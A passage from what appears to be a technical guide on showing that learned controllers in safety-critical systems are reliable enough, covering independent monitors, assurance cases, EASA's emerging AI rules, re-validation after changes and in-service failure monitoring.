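Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. They cite a draft guide for British nuclear power stations under which designers could not assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection had to come from separate mechanisms.

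The separate monitor that guards a learned controller during hardware tests could stay in place during use. Suppose the controller causes a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of these. An accident then happens once in ten million hours on average.

Testers need about 30,000 demands without a miss to show the monitor's rate. Waiting for the controller to produce them would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole system for a rate of one accident in ten million hours. The monitor saves testing time only if testers can create the demands on purpose, or if the monitor is simple enough to verify by other means. Artificial demands must also resemble real ones. If the controller's real failures come from a broken speed sensor that the monitor also uses, a test with working sensors will miss the problem.

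### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that divides the main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) mentions a version called Assurance 2.0, which also deals explicitly with defeaters, or reasons a step in the argument might be wrong. For the ten valves, a defeater would be that they all came from one batch.

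The structure makes doubts visible, but it doesn't remove them. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which an analysis concludes that a mishap has a probability of 10⁻⁷ per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong, and the probability would then be 10⁻², the figure to believe is

0.9 · 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 · 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

The doubt outweighs the analysis by a factor of 10,000. Strigini recommends looking for a backup claim that holds even if the main one fails. A backup claim of 10⁻⁴ improves the result to about 10⁻⁵. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) use the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant to illustrate that such doubt is realistic.

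None of these replies refutes the 1993 arguments. They replace test hours with other evidence, such as a verified monitor or a developer's record, so the reliability claim can be no stronger than that evidence. Before a learned controller enters service, nobody can currently show that, on its own, it will fail no more than once per billion hours.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, is writing rules for learned components. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the agency asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The evidence includes robustness tests, records of how the developers selected and labelled the training data, control of software versions, and monitoring in service. EASA suggests that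 authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions.

These questions closely match the parts of a claim. EASA's paper doesn't require a set number of tests, because the agency wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. Developers also have to work out much of the detail themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives no further guidance on how to define the operational domain, and proposes a method for doing so.

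Most of this is not yet binding. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that in September 2026 EASA had yet to respond to the public comments, and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace, a news site, the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA's first guidance on reinforcement learning is a draft concept paper from June 2026, which it opened for ten weeks of comments. Meanwhile, according to its 2023 roadmap, EASA has applied its earlier concept papers to individual projects through special conditions.

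The proposed aviation rules respond to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. In June 2026, the EU Council approved changes to simplify the EU's AI rules, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), so developers should check any timetable for the Act published before then.

In other industries, standards describe much of the expected evidence. Salako and Muhammad summarise the standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI, and UL 4600 gives reviewers a structure for examining a safety argument. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, which covers industrial systems in general, highly recommends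 statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but includes the caveat that very high reliability is hard to show this way.

### When a claim stops applying

A claim applies to the version, plants and conditions it specifies, so a change to any of them calls for new evidence.

| Change | New evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Retrained or retuned controller | A new series of runs |
| New hardware revision or supplier | Runs on several of the new units, and a sweep with their measured constants |
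| New sensor, computer or sampling rate | New delay and gain margins, then runs |
| Wear beyond the tested range | Runs on worn units or with worn parts |
| New load, climate or task | A sweep over the wider ranges, and runs under the new conditions |

*Physical AI* likewise requires validating new weights before release. How much of the old evidence still counts depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate the additional miles needed for the car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million more, and if only 80% sure, 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its target, and has no such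 direct confidence in the new one. The same figures apply if the car stays the same but moves to another city.

Wear and gradual changes in use don't begin on a known date, so only monitoring can reveal them. EASA expects operators to look for declining performance, changes in the input data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. For a throttle valve, a slow rise in tracking error could give warning before any run fails.

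### Updating the claim in service

Service records can also strengthen a claim. If valve A completes 1,000 scored runs in service with two failures, and the runs are independent, they support a success rate of at least 99.4%. As with test runs, the team has to set the period in advance, such as the first three months.

The records need enough detail to support the reliability claim. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging the software version, inputs and operating conditions for each decision. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can miss a danger or intervene needlessly, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish the two. They found that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such coarse records can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Interventions are also hard to score, because if the car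 brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out from the data whether it would have crashed otherwise.

A cautious operator can expand use in stages. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose a method that keeps the risk acceptable at each stage and uses safe operation so far to justify the next. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how fast use can expand. After 900 hours without a failure, an observer with no other evidence can be 90% confident that the next 100 hours will be failure-free, but only 10% confident of reaching a total of 9,000 hours without a failure. Stages therefore limit the exposure at any one time but do not replace evidence from before deployment.

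The operator also needs a rule for withdrawing the claim. If the true success rate is 94.2%, a batch of fifty runs will have seven or more failures only about 2.5% of the time. The operator could treat seven failures in a batch as an alarm and return to an earlier version or a conventional controller. Checking many batches will probably produce an occasional false alarm, and the operator can raise the threshold if false alarms are expensive and failures are not dangerous.
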